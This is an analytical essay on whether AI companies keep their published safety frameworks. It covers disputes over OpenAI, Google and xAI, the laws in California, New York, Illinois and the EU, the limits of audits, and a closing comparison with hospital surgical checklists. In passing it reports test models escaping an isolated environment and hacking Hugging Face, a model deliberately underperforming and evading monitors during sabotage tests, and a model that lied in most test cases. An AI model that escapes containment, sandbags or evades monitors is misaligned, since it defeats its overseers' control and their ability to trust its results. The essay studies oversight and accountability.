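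The text gives OpenAI some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address involves autonomy. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already proposed to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area. If the cyber rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that proposal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. The critics' reading is more natural, though the framework's wording is less clear than Calvin suggests.

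Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in its report is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

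On the day of the release, OpenAI published a note explaining what it had meant and saying it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. That may be true, but an outsider can't tell whether the rule had always been narrower than its wording or OpenAI had just narrowed it. A developer that had copied the table earlier might have ended up with a stricter rule than OpenAI's.

California's attorney general could investigate, but his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment, the same safeguards discussed above. The attack showed why such safeguards matter, but it didn't settle what the rule had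 required in February.

### Deep Think and the tests of its predecessor

On 12 February, a week after the Codex release, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the update. Gallagher describes the exchange on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so the account of Google's replies comes from the group accusing it. Google's framework, as she quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

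A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model therefore applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and that people had used that model for seven days before it was announced.

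Her inference is plausible but rests on timing. Google may have improved the old model's reasoning mode and finished a new model in the same week. But Google's first reply is weak even if it is accurate, because the commitment, as quoted, depends on how well the updated product performs, not on whether the underlying model is new. A developer can get much better results from the same model by giving it more time to work on a problem, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. A higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't prove that the model has become more dangerous, but the evaluations are meant to test whether it has.

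Google's second reply is a better defence. If Google ran the additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise and only failed to publish the evidence. But in the replies as Gallagher reports them, Google doesn't say what it tested, when, or what it found. It could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the dates and a summary of the results.

The delay also matters if Gallagher is right about the model. A card that appears a week late is too late for people who have already chosen the model, though it can still inform later users. It also leaves readers unsure whether the developer finished testing before the launch or in the week after.

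### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from the framework at issue in the Codex dispute, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The document sets out three tiers of increasing capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without a table of tiers.

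OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published tiers for any of them. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its main objection was that OpenAI had not published an assessment of loss of control, a danger the company had been warning about.

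OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described its older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices match specific legal requirements. In this reply, OpenAI didn't explain why it left out the tiers.

The newer framework partly supports the accusation. OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. But it also wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but in the framework's section on safeguards, OpenAI says only that it tailors them "as appropriate".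 The Midas Project therefore has a stronger case about the missing assessment than about the missing numbers.

OpenAI did publish a good deal of relevant evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, reported that Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

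These results come close to OpenAI's description of Tier 2 for loss of control, which includes the ability to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI didn't publish a tier, so readers can't tell whether it considers "sometimes" close enough to "reliably".

OpenAI revised the system card on 22 and 29 September, after the accusation, but its change log doesn't mention adding any tiers.

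OpenAI seems to have acted on its older framework. It classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reports that it encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, required alignment tests before internal use, and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. This is the company's own account, and the attack on Hugging Face had already given it a strong reason to tighten its controls. Still, if the account is accurate, this is the best example in these disputes of a company changing its behaviour to comply with its framework.

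A developer adopting OpenAI's framework would have to choose between two documents. OpenAI's published decisions about Astra refer to the older one. A developer might prefer the newer one because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy regulators, but a developer that copied only that document could miss the rules OpenAI used in those decisions.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

A breach is easiest to see when a company publishes both a numerical limit and a result. xAI set a limit of 50% for lying on the MASK test, and a week later it released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

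Outsiders can compare editions of a framework, check when a model card appeared, and look for results that a company promised to publish. They usually can't see when the company ran a test, who argued against a release, or how its staff use a model that isn't yet public. Google may have run every test it needed to, and OpenAI may have assigned Astra's tiers in an internal document, but there would be no public record of either.

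The decision about whether a model has reached a threshold is especially hard to check. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has explained why the company later dropped its commitment to pause. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But an outsider who sees only the statement that a model is below the threshold can't tell whether that pressure affected the decision.

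These disputes also can't show how often companies break their commitments. The Midas Project looks for violations, and a company that runs its tests on time is unlikely to make the news. Companies that disclose more are also easier to accuse. The case against OpenAI over Codex depends heavily on the company's own admission that its monitoring was inadequate for the formal report.

A regulator or a court can ask for records that the public can't see. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or oversight (L.A. Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The state also blames these failures for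 at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

The L.A. Times describes legal claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, not of failure to follow a published framework. The case may therefore end without a ruling on either of the Midas Project's accusations. It could still bring out internal records showing what OpenAI's staff tested and what they knew. The state's claims are so far only allegations.

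None of the three disputes involves an adopter, and Wang and colleagues studied only what companies had published. Direct evidence of an adopter's conduct would have to come from its records or its staff. G42 is a good company to study because the one-year timetable it published with its framework has ended. A researcher with access could check when the governance board first met, whether it ever delayed a model, and whether the promised yearly audit took place.

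## Laws and audits that check the document

A company that breaks a voluntary framework loses some credibility. If a law requires the framework, the company can also lose money, and a public official may gain access to its records. This gives the company more reason to carry out the steps in its document, which should help close the conduct gap. But under most of these laws the company still writes the document, so it largely decides what there is to enforce.

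### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that broke its own policy used to face little more than bad publicity. Because the law requires compliance with the framework, a breach now also violates state law, even if the law did not require the company to make that particular promise.

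In the framework, the developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, protection of model weights, safety incidents and risks from the company's own use of its models. The statute doesn't set a threshold or require a particular safeguard when a model crosses one. A developer could describe a trial with 200 volunteers and a fixed limit, or write that it consults experts as appropriate. A court might reject the second answer as too thin, but the statute sets no minimum for the court to apply.

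When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, it must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may black out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it must keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith.

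These duties apply to few companies. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with such a model has to publish a report when it releases it, but doesn't need a framework. The law therefore doesn't require most small companies that adopt another developer's framework to have one. The California Legislature acknowledged in the September 2025 text of the bill that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

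Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher doubts that this deters a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year when she wrote. The total could be much higher if a court counted many separate violations, but even that would do little to deter a company that expects nobody to notice.

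Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 passed without such audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

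### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. An office with its own staff could look for problems before anyone complains, which an attorney general with many other duties may not do.

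Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as the first of these laws to require independent audits of large developers. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. For the first time in the United States, auditors will have to examine a developer's conduct every year, even if no one suspects a breach. Tam describes them as compliance audits, so they may show whether a company retested its model on time but not whether the test was any good.

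All three states use the same computing threshold, and their laws apply to any developer whose models are available to their residents. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Not all of them will belong to companies with enough revenue to need a framework, but the number of developers that need one is likely to grow, and newcomers will have plenty of existing frameworks to copy.

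### The EU Code as a template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. The Act leaves most of the method open, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies one. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while developers that have refused to sign, such as Meta, must do so another way.

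A signatory to the Code's safety chapter writes a framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. For each risk, the company must set out measurable tiers of danger, the safeguards planned for each tier, and a way of deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when its models will reach the next tier and state who is responsible for what. The company then writes a separate report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable, and normally submits it before putting the model on the European market.

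The Code therefore works much like a documentation template, in which the company fills in the content under headings that others chose. It calls for measurable tiers, but the company decides where they begin. xAI credited the Code for some of the terminology in its June 2026 framework, but that edition dropped the numerical thresholds that earlier editions had included. However, the Code lets signatories publish only a summary, so the AI Office may have numbers that the public can't see.

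METR's example framework based on the Code is in the public domain, so anyone may use it, but METR warns that it "may not necessarily fully adhere" to the Code. A developer could fill in every blank and still fall short of the European rules, so it would have to read the Code as well.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

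| Rule | Applies from | Computing operations that bring a model under it | Routine check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 | None of the company's compliance |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Oversight by a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 | Independent audit every year |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement of the Act from August 2026 | More than 10^25 | AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model |

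### A stricter promise is easier to break

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its filter will block 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 attack prompts, then releases a model with a filter that blocks 985. Under SB 53, the developer has broken its own framework and could face a fine. A competitor uses the same filter and gets the same result, but it promised only "appropriate mitigations", so it has probably not broken its framework. Both models are equally safe, but the developer that made the more useful promise faces the greater risk of a lawsuit.

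The developer could improve its filter, which is what the law is meant to encourage, or soften the sentence, which takes much less work. SB 53 allows the softer wording if the developer publishes it with a justification within 30 days. Customers, employees and journalists may object to a weaker promise, which gives the developer some reason to keep the original, but they can't impose a fine.

A third option is to keep the strict promise in a document that doesn't count as the legal framework. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar rules. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply.

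The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts capabilities into tiers and, in Anthropic's words, "explains our approach to mitigations". The older policy, then in version 2.2, had no formal capability threshold for some of these risks. But it tied the thresholds it did have to specific safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "required security and deployment mitigations", and included a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put them in place.

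Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. On her reading, Anthropic made only vague commitments in this framework, which California can enforce, and put its detailed ones in a document the state can't enforce. She infers that the framework was designed to make audits easy to pass. The difference between the two documents doesn't establish that motive, since Anthropic may have wanted one text that would suit several regulators.

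SB 53 also covers the voluntary policy to some extent, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic knowingly claimed to have carried out a safeguard in its voluntary policy when it hadn't, the attorney general might have a case. Missing a deadline in that policy and admitting it would not break this rule.

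Anthropic had argued that SB 53 ensures that companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly". This is accurate, but the protection is rather limited. Eight weeks after the law took effect, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the version containing the pause commitment. If the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could still have removed the commitment by publishing a justification, and it explained the change publicly anyway. But because the policy was separate from that framework, breaching the pause commitment during those eight weeks would not in itself have violated SB 53.

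### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI also has a legal framework alongside its voluntary one. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that California requires, so the company is legally bound to follow it. The document names California's law and the EU Code, but not New York's law or Illinois's, although OpenAI published it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq's description of it as a voluntary document designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois is therefore only partly right.

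OpenAI states that the new document is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go further. The new document serves as the full framework for California, but only as a public summary of a longer safety and security framework for Europe. The AI Office may therefore have a detailed text to compare with OpenAI's conduct, while California's attorney general has to start with the shorter document.

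Some of OpenAI's commitments are firm. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until it adds enough protection. It will assess the framework at least once a year. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, though it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

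Some sentences in OpenAI's document leave it free to do very little. One says OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts on risks and safeguards, which is arguably the description SB 53 requires of how a developer approaches the use of third parties. OpenAI also promises a written plan to correct any failure to follow the EU Code, but makes no such promise about California's law. The document seems to track what each authority asks for.

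OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document, though safety staff can propose them and a board committee reviews the important ones. Lawyers are a sensible choice for a document about legal duties, but their job is to keep the company from breaking its commitments, and softer wording can do that just as effectively as a stronger safeguard.

### The case for flexible law

A company may have good reasons to keep two documents. A voluntary policy lets it try out rules that might turn out to be wrong. If every sentence in the policy could lead to a fine, the company would try fewer such rules, and its lawyers would remove some it already had. OpenAI also gives a more technical reason. Its voluntary framework uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model, so it would still cover a dangerous model trained below the legal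 compute threshold.

This argument is strongest when the company actually follows the stricter document, as OpenAI appears to have done when it tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra. The arrangement would be hard to defend if a company used the voluntary policy only to impress readers and made its decisions by the legal one. Outsiders can't easily tell which document a company uses, but internal records of release decisions would show it.

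SB 53's supporters defend the law's open wording on similar grounds. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a flexible set of requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Gallagher reports a stronger version of this argument from Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead.

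Another argument for modest laws is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest bills mirroring industry practice had become law. Once enacted, a weak duty can produce evidence and be strengthened later. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed its law without them.

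Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies. She points to American accounting, where an independent non-profit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. An AI equivalent could revise a threshold without waiting for a legislature, and a developer couldn't lower it before a launch. The comparison is weaker on the content of the rules, because AI researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a filter makes a biological attack less likely, whereas accountants broadly agree on what a company's debts are.

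Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to protect better against models that bypass a company's internal security. OpenAI had just learned from the break-in why this monitoring was necessary, and it would also benefit if its competitors had to pay for the same precautions.

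### Audits of procedure

An audit is supposed to provide an independent check on a company's claims, but its value depends on what the auditor may judge. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy limited its roughly yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer might check whether Anthropic ran a required test, wrote the report and obtained the right signature, but would not assess whether the test was hard enough or whether the signer should have refused.

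Such an audit could catch many conduct gaps, such as a late retest, because the dates would show them. It would miss results gaps and text gaps. An adopter with a text gap, such as one that had deleted the retest requirement from the framework it copied, would pass that part of the audit because its own document would set no deadline for a retest.

Audits are limited in this way for practical reasons. An auditor can check dates and signatures without knowing how to make a pathogen, and the company doesn't have to reveal its most sensitive test results. There is also no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. But readers may mistake a clean procedural audit for evidence that the model is safe.

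Anthropic's policy has since provided for broader external review. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as overall assessments of risk that go beyond the company's earlier system cards. External reviewers of these reports can dispute the company's reasoning as well as its record-keeping. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a reviewer they expect to agree with them.

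ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, takes the procedural approach further. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. An auditor from a certification body checks that the organisation assesses its risks, assigns people to deal with them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard lists controls, and an organisation may leave out those that don't apply if it explains why. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

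The certificate applies to the organisation and not to any model. The standard sets no score on a test of biological knowledge at which a model would fail. A developer selling a dangerous model could therefore hold the same certificate as one selling a well-protected model, as long as both followed processes that met the standard. The certificate still has some value, because a small adopter with no routine for assessing risks would have to create one, and an outside auditor would return each year to check whether it still worked.

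Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In a description of its safety work, Anthropic says that accredited certifications give "independent validation" of its risk framework. A management certificate does this only in a narrow sense, because the auditor can confirm that the company has a process for managing risk and follows it, but not that its capability thresholds are set at the right level.

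The same problem affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no detailed technical standard for what the auditor must test. Each company will therefore have a large say in what "intended" means for the controls it designed.

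### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain software to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations.

The audit compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races. Suppose the software advances 40 of 100 male applicants and 28 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the "impact ratio" is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio and doesn't forbid using the software if the ratio is low, though applicants could still sue under other laws.

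For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. If a recruiter gives the software's score no more weight than any other factor, the employer may not need an audit. The employer decides whether this describes its own practice and doesn't have to publish the decision. A missing report can therefore mean that the employer uses no such software, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

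Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them or stopped using the software before they had to publish anything. If they stopped, the law did some good that doesn't appear in the public record, but if they kept using the software without posting the audit, applicants saw only the good results.

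In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. A low number is to be expected, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

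The difference between one suspected violation and 17 is probably the most useful result for anyone writing an AI safety law. The companies and the law were the same, so the count depended heavily on who looked and how carefully. A full investigation might show that some of the 17 were not violations, but a regulator that had found only one would not have investigated the others.

SB 53 avoids part of New York City's problem because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and these are harder to dispute than how a recruiter uses a score. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and employees know far more than job applicants do. But the developer still decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, much as a New York employer decides whether the hiring law covers its software.

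### What California may change

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. The report defends the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. This aim is more modest than making each framework safe, and SB 53 may achieve it even if many frameworks are poor.

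They also recommend that California strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They say the amount of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape the law's effect. More detail would help an attorney general, who can't compare a company's conduct with a test or limit that its framework doesn't state.

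The report describes SB 53 as giving the government power to verify companies' claims, which seems to conflict with the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both are partly right. The state receives summaries and incident reports and can investigate a suspicious case, but the law doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether a company follows its framework. Some people involved in the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in this question. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Californian office that receives companies' reports, while Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

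Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. A common baseline would weaken the incentive to promise less, since a company with a vaguer framework would still have to meet the same standard. But if the standard were badly chosen, every company would have the same gap.

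The legislature would have to act on these proposals. California has already passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The state could therefore have qualified auditors before it has a baseline for them to apply. An auditor checking whether a developer complies with its own framework would then have to use whatever thresholds and safeguards the developer chose to write down.

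## What hospitals learned from safety checklists

Nobody has measured whether AI developers that adopt a safety framework go on to cause less harm than those that don't. Hospitals have made the equivalent comparison for safety checklists several times. Thousands of hospitals adopted the same published checklists, some eagerly and some under pressure from a health ministry, and they routinely record deaths and infections. The results conflict, and much of the debate is about whether the checklists failed or the hospitals never really used them.

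### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points in an operation.

| Pause | When | What people confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity, the operation and the place on the body; allergies; breathing risks; a working blood-oxygen monitor; preparations for heavy bleeding |
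| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient, operation and site again; the difficult steps ahead; sterile equipment; antibiotics within the last hour; scans on display |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The name of the operation; the count of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

Some items prompt a step that protects the patient directly, such as giving antibiotics properly, which earlier studies had found cuts wound infections by 33% to 88%. Other items, such as the introductions, have no medical content. They are meant to get the team talking before the surgeon cuts, so that everyone knows whether the basic steps are complete and a nurse who has noticed a problem has an obvious moment to mention it.

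The timing is therefore a core component. If the anaesthetist has forgotten the antibiotic, a team that stops to check before the incision can still give it. A nurse who fills in the form alone at the end of the operation can only record the mistake, and she may tick the box out of habit.

### The eight pilot hospitals

The first large test took place in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The share who suffered a major complication in hospital within 30 days fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

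The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. They still missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients, so these results came from a checklist that teams followed only in part.

One hospital fits the intended explanation well. It had given antibiotics at the right time to 29.8% of the patients who needed them. With the checklist this rose to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital was already carrying out all six steps for 94% of its patients and did no better on them afterwards, but its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the conversations helped, which the researchers could not measure, or perhaps something other than the checklist had changed.

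The study did not compare these hospitals with others that carried on as before. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year to limit the influence of unrelated improvements. They also checked whether complications fell because people behaved better with a researcher in the room, and found that this was not the reason. But staff still knew their hospital was in a study. Each hospital also had four things that do not come with a downloaded checklist, namely a local project leader, support from its managers, a full-time data collector and a report on its own weak points.

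There were also few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after, judging from the published rates. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Health authorities acted after a single study. Hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to adopt the checklist, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. A decade after the launch, Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* found that facilities in 70% of countries reported using the checklist.

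### Ontario's hospitals

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to start publicly reporting in July 2010 how often they used a surgical checklist. More than a third of the hospitals in the resulting study had started using one in April 2010 alone, three months before the reporting began. Most used a Canadian version of the WHO list.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted a safety checklist. After June 2010, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Yet the death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

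The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The researchers' estimate for the odds of death ranges from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the pilot study. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, about 64 fewer people died across the 106,370 operations in the later period, which would be worthwhile for a change that costs so little.

The team also found that hospitals that adopted checklists early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than late adopters. In contrast, American hospitals that adopted quality management early did do better than those that adopted it late.

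### What the records missed

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed the checklist, and nobody observed the operations for the study. When researchers have observed operations, they have usually found lower compliance than the hospitals' records show.

A 2017 review by Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues, *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists*, describes a children's hospital that reported excellent compliance with its surgical checklist. Auditors found that teams completed more than half of the items in only 4 of 142 operations. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and Hawkins blamed the skipped items on poor introduction of the checklist. Staff didn't understand who was supposed to do what, when to do it or what the checklist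 was for. The checklist had also been written for adults and didn't suit children very well.

The hospital's paperwork hid this conduct gap, even if nobody lied. If "used the checklist" means that the form is in the file, a nurse can truthfully report that the team used it.

The problem extends beyond one hospital. Salgado, Barber and Danic argued that researchers can't fully measure a checklist's effect without accurately assessing how teams carry it out, and they used audio recordings of operating teams to make that assessment. In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. But *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which drew on 854 direct observations from ten hospitals there, found that teams often did not follow it fully.

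Checklist use can also fall quickly. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* tracked a hospital for eight months after staff received training. In May, the first full month, the researchers found checklists for 89% of operations under general anaesthetic. By November they found them for 18%, a decline that an evaluation in May alone would have missed.

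The children's hospital later raised adherence to its checklist from 30% to 96% of operations over two years, according to an article summarised by ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation. The article appears to be *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (2014), by Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy. Staff helped rewrite the checklist for their own patients, and the hospital explained what each item meant. It had originally expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified their role. The rise in adherence doesn't show that fewer children came to harm.

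### Weighing the explanations

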